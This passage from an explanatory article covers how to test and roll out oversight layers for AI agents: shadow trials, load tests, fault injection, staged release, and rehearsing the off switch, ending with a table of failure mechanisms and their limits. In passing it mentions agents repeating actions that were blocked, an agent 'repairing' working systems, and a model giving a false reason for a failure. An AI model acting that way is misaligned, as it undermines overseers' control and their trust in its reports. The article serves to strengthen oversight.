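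The new layer should run alongside the existing ones so that engineers can count the problems only it catches. Engineers should also record which model version makes each decision. When Yang requested verdicts from one model, a different version supplied 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the substitution was the version recorded with each call.

Deployment should stop if the measured rates fail the net-benefit rule, or if the layer catches nothing that the existing layers miss. Even a good result leaves out the retries, workarounds and further blocks that a real block would cause, because the layer blocks nothing during the trial.

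### Overloading the layer and breaking it on purpose

An oversight layer that cannot act can still overload a service, as OpenAI's monitor did. Load tests should therefore use a system as large as the real one and measure the load on every shared component, as well as the layer's own processor and memory use.

If a full-size copy is too expensive, engineers can test several smaller sizes and extrapolate. In the earlier example of a monitor that reads every program's record, doubling the number of servers quadruples the reads, so tests with 50, 100 and 200 servers would be enough to predict the load at 2,000.

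They should also send a burst of work well above capacity, return to normal traffic, and wait to see whether the service recovers without help. They should stop the deployment if it doesn't, or if the projected load at full scale exceeds what any shared component can handle.

Engineers then deliberately break the layer in a test system, a practice called fault injection. They can crash it, slow it down, cut off its database, give it a damaged configuration file, or make it flag everything or return a plausible wrong answer. For a guardrail, they can insert a single false block, the test suggested earlier for refusal cascades.

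Each fault needs an expected result, set in advance, such as "deletions stop and reading continues". Deployment should stop if the layer fails open where the company chose to fail closed, or the reverse. It should also stop if the layer removes more capacity than its limit allows, or if each false block leads, on average, to at least one further block.

### Releasing the layer in stages and switching it off

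The layer can then start acting on a small share of real work, perhaps 1%, while similar work is left unchanged for comparison. If it checks 100 actions a day with a false positive rate of 0.4%, it should wrongly block about three a week. If it blocks 20 or 30, there is a problem that the trial run didn't reveal, such as agents repeating their blocked actions.

An early stage should include one of the largest groups of servers, because load problems may not appear in small ones. Each stage also has to last long enough for delayed effects to show. During OpenAI's rollout, saved network addresses hid the damage for minutes, but a fault that appears only when a password expires or a weekly job runs can stay hidden for days.

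Before the release starts, the company should decide which results will halt it, such as more failed tasks or slower responses than in the comparison group. Otherwise, people can easily explain away an early warning. Because harmful actions are rare, the comparison will show wrongful blocks and delays long before it shows any benefit, so evidence of the benefit has to come mainly from the planted examples.

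Engineers should rehearse switching the layer off before the first stage, and again before the last, when the layer is carrying a heavier load. Cloudflare's kill switch failed in a case that nobody had tried, so the person on call should do the rehearsal through the emergency access route, while the layer is broken and the system is busy. They should then check that the service works without the layer and keeps working when the layer is turned back on.

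The time needed to remove the layer affects the result of the net-benefit rule. If an outage costs $250,000 an hour and engineers need four hours to remove the layer, a failure costs $1 million. If they need only 24 minutes, it costs $100,000. When one action in 20,000 is harmful, the layer pays for itself only with the faster removal. Deployment should stop if the rehearsal takes longer than the time used in the calculation, or if only one person knows how to remove the layer.

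A company under attack may have to shorten the trial run and the early stages, but it should still rehearse the off switch, because a layer built in a hurry is more likely to need switching off. The tests go out of date as the system grows, the agents change or a provider replaces a model, so the company should repeat the relevant ones after each major change.

### The limit for each kind of failure

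Each way that oversight causes harm has a limit that can contain it:

| Failure mechanism | Limit that contains it |
|---|---|
| Retries multiply load | Retry at one layer only, with a retry budget or circuit breaker |
| Overload continues after its cause has gone | Refuse enough work early for the queue to clear |
| A monitor overloads the system it measures | Cap its requests to shared components |
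| A slow guardrail delays everyone | Keep spare capacity and give each team its own share |
| A broken check blocks or allows everything | Choose fail open or fail closed separately for each check |
| An outage puts the off switch out of reach | Keep emergency access that does not depend on the failed system |
| False health checks remove working servers | Cap the capacity that automation can remove |
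| An agent repairs something that works | Require new evidence before any irreversible action |
| A check triggers itself | Use a re-entry guard and a cap on consecutive blocks |
| A repair loop damages good code | Cap attempts and spending, and keep the best tested version |
| One fault causes an alert flood | Group alerts by known cause |
| Reviewers approve without reading | Ask only about actions that are hard to undo |
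| One wrongful block causes more | Label blocks separately from errors and pass them to a person |
| A model gives a false reason for a failure | Require a failure status and check it against the log |
| Several layers miss the same cases | Combine different kinds of check and test them together |
| Nobody acts on a problem everyone can see | Name one owner with authority over the whole system |
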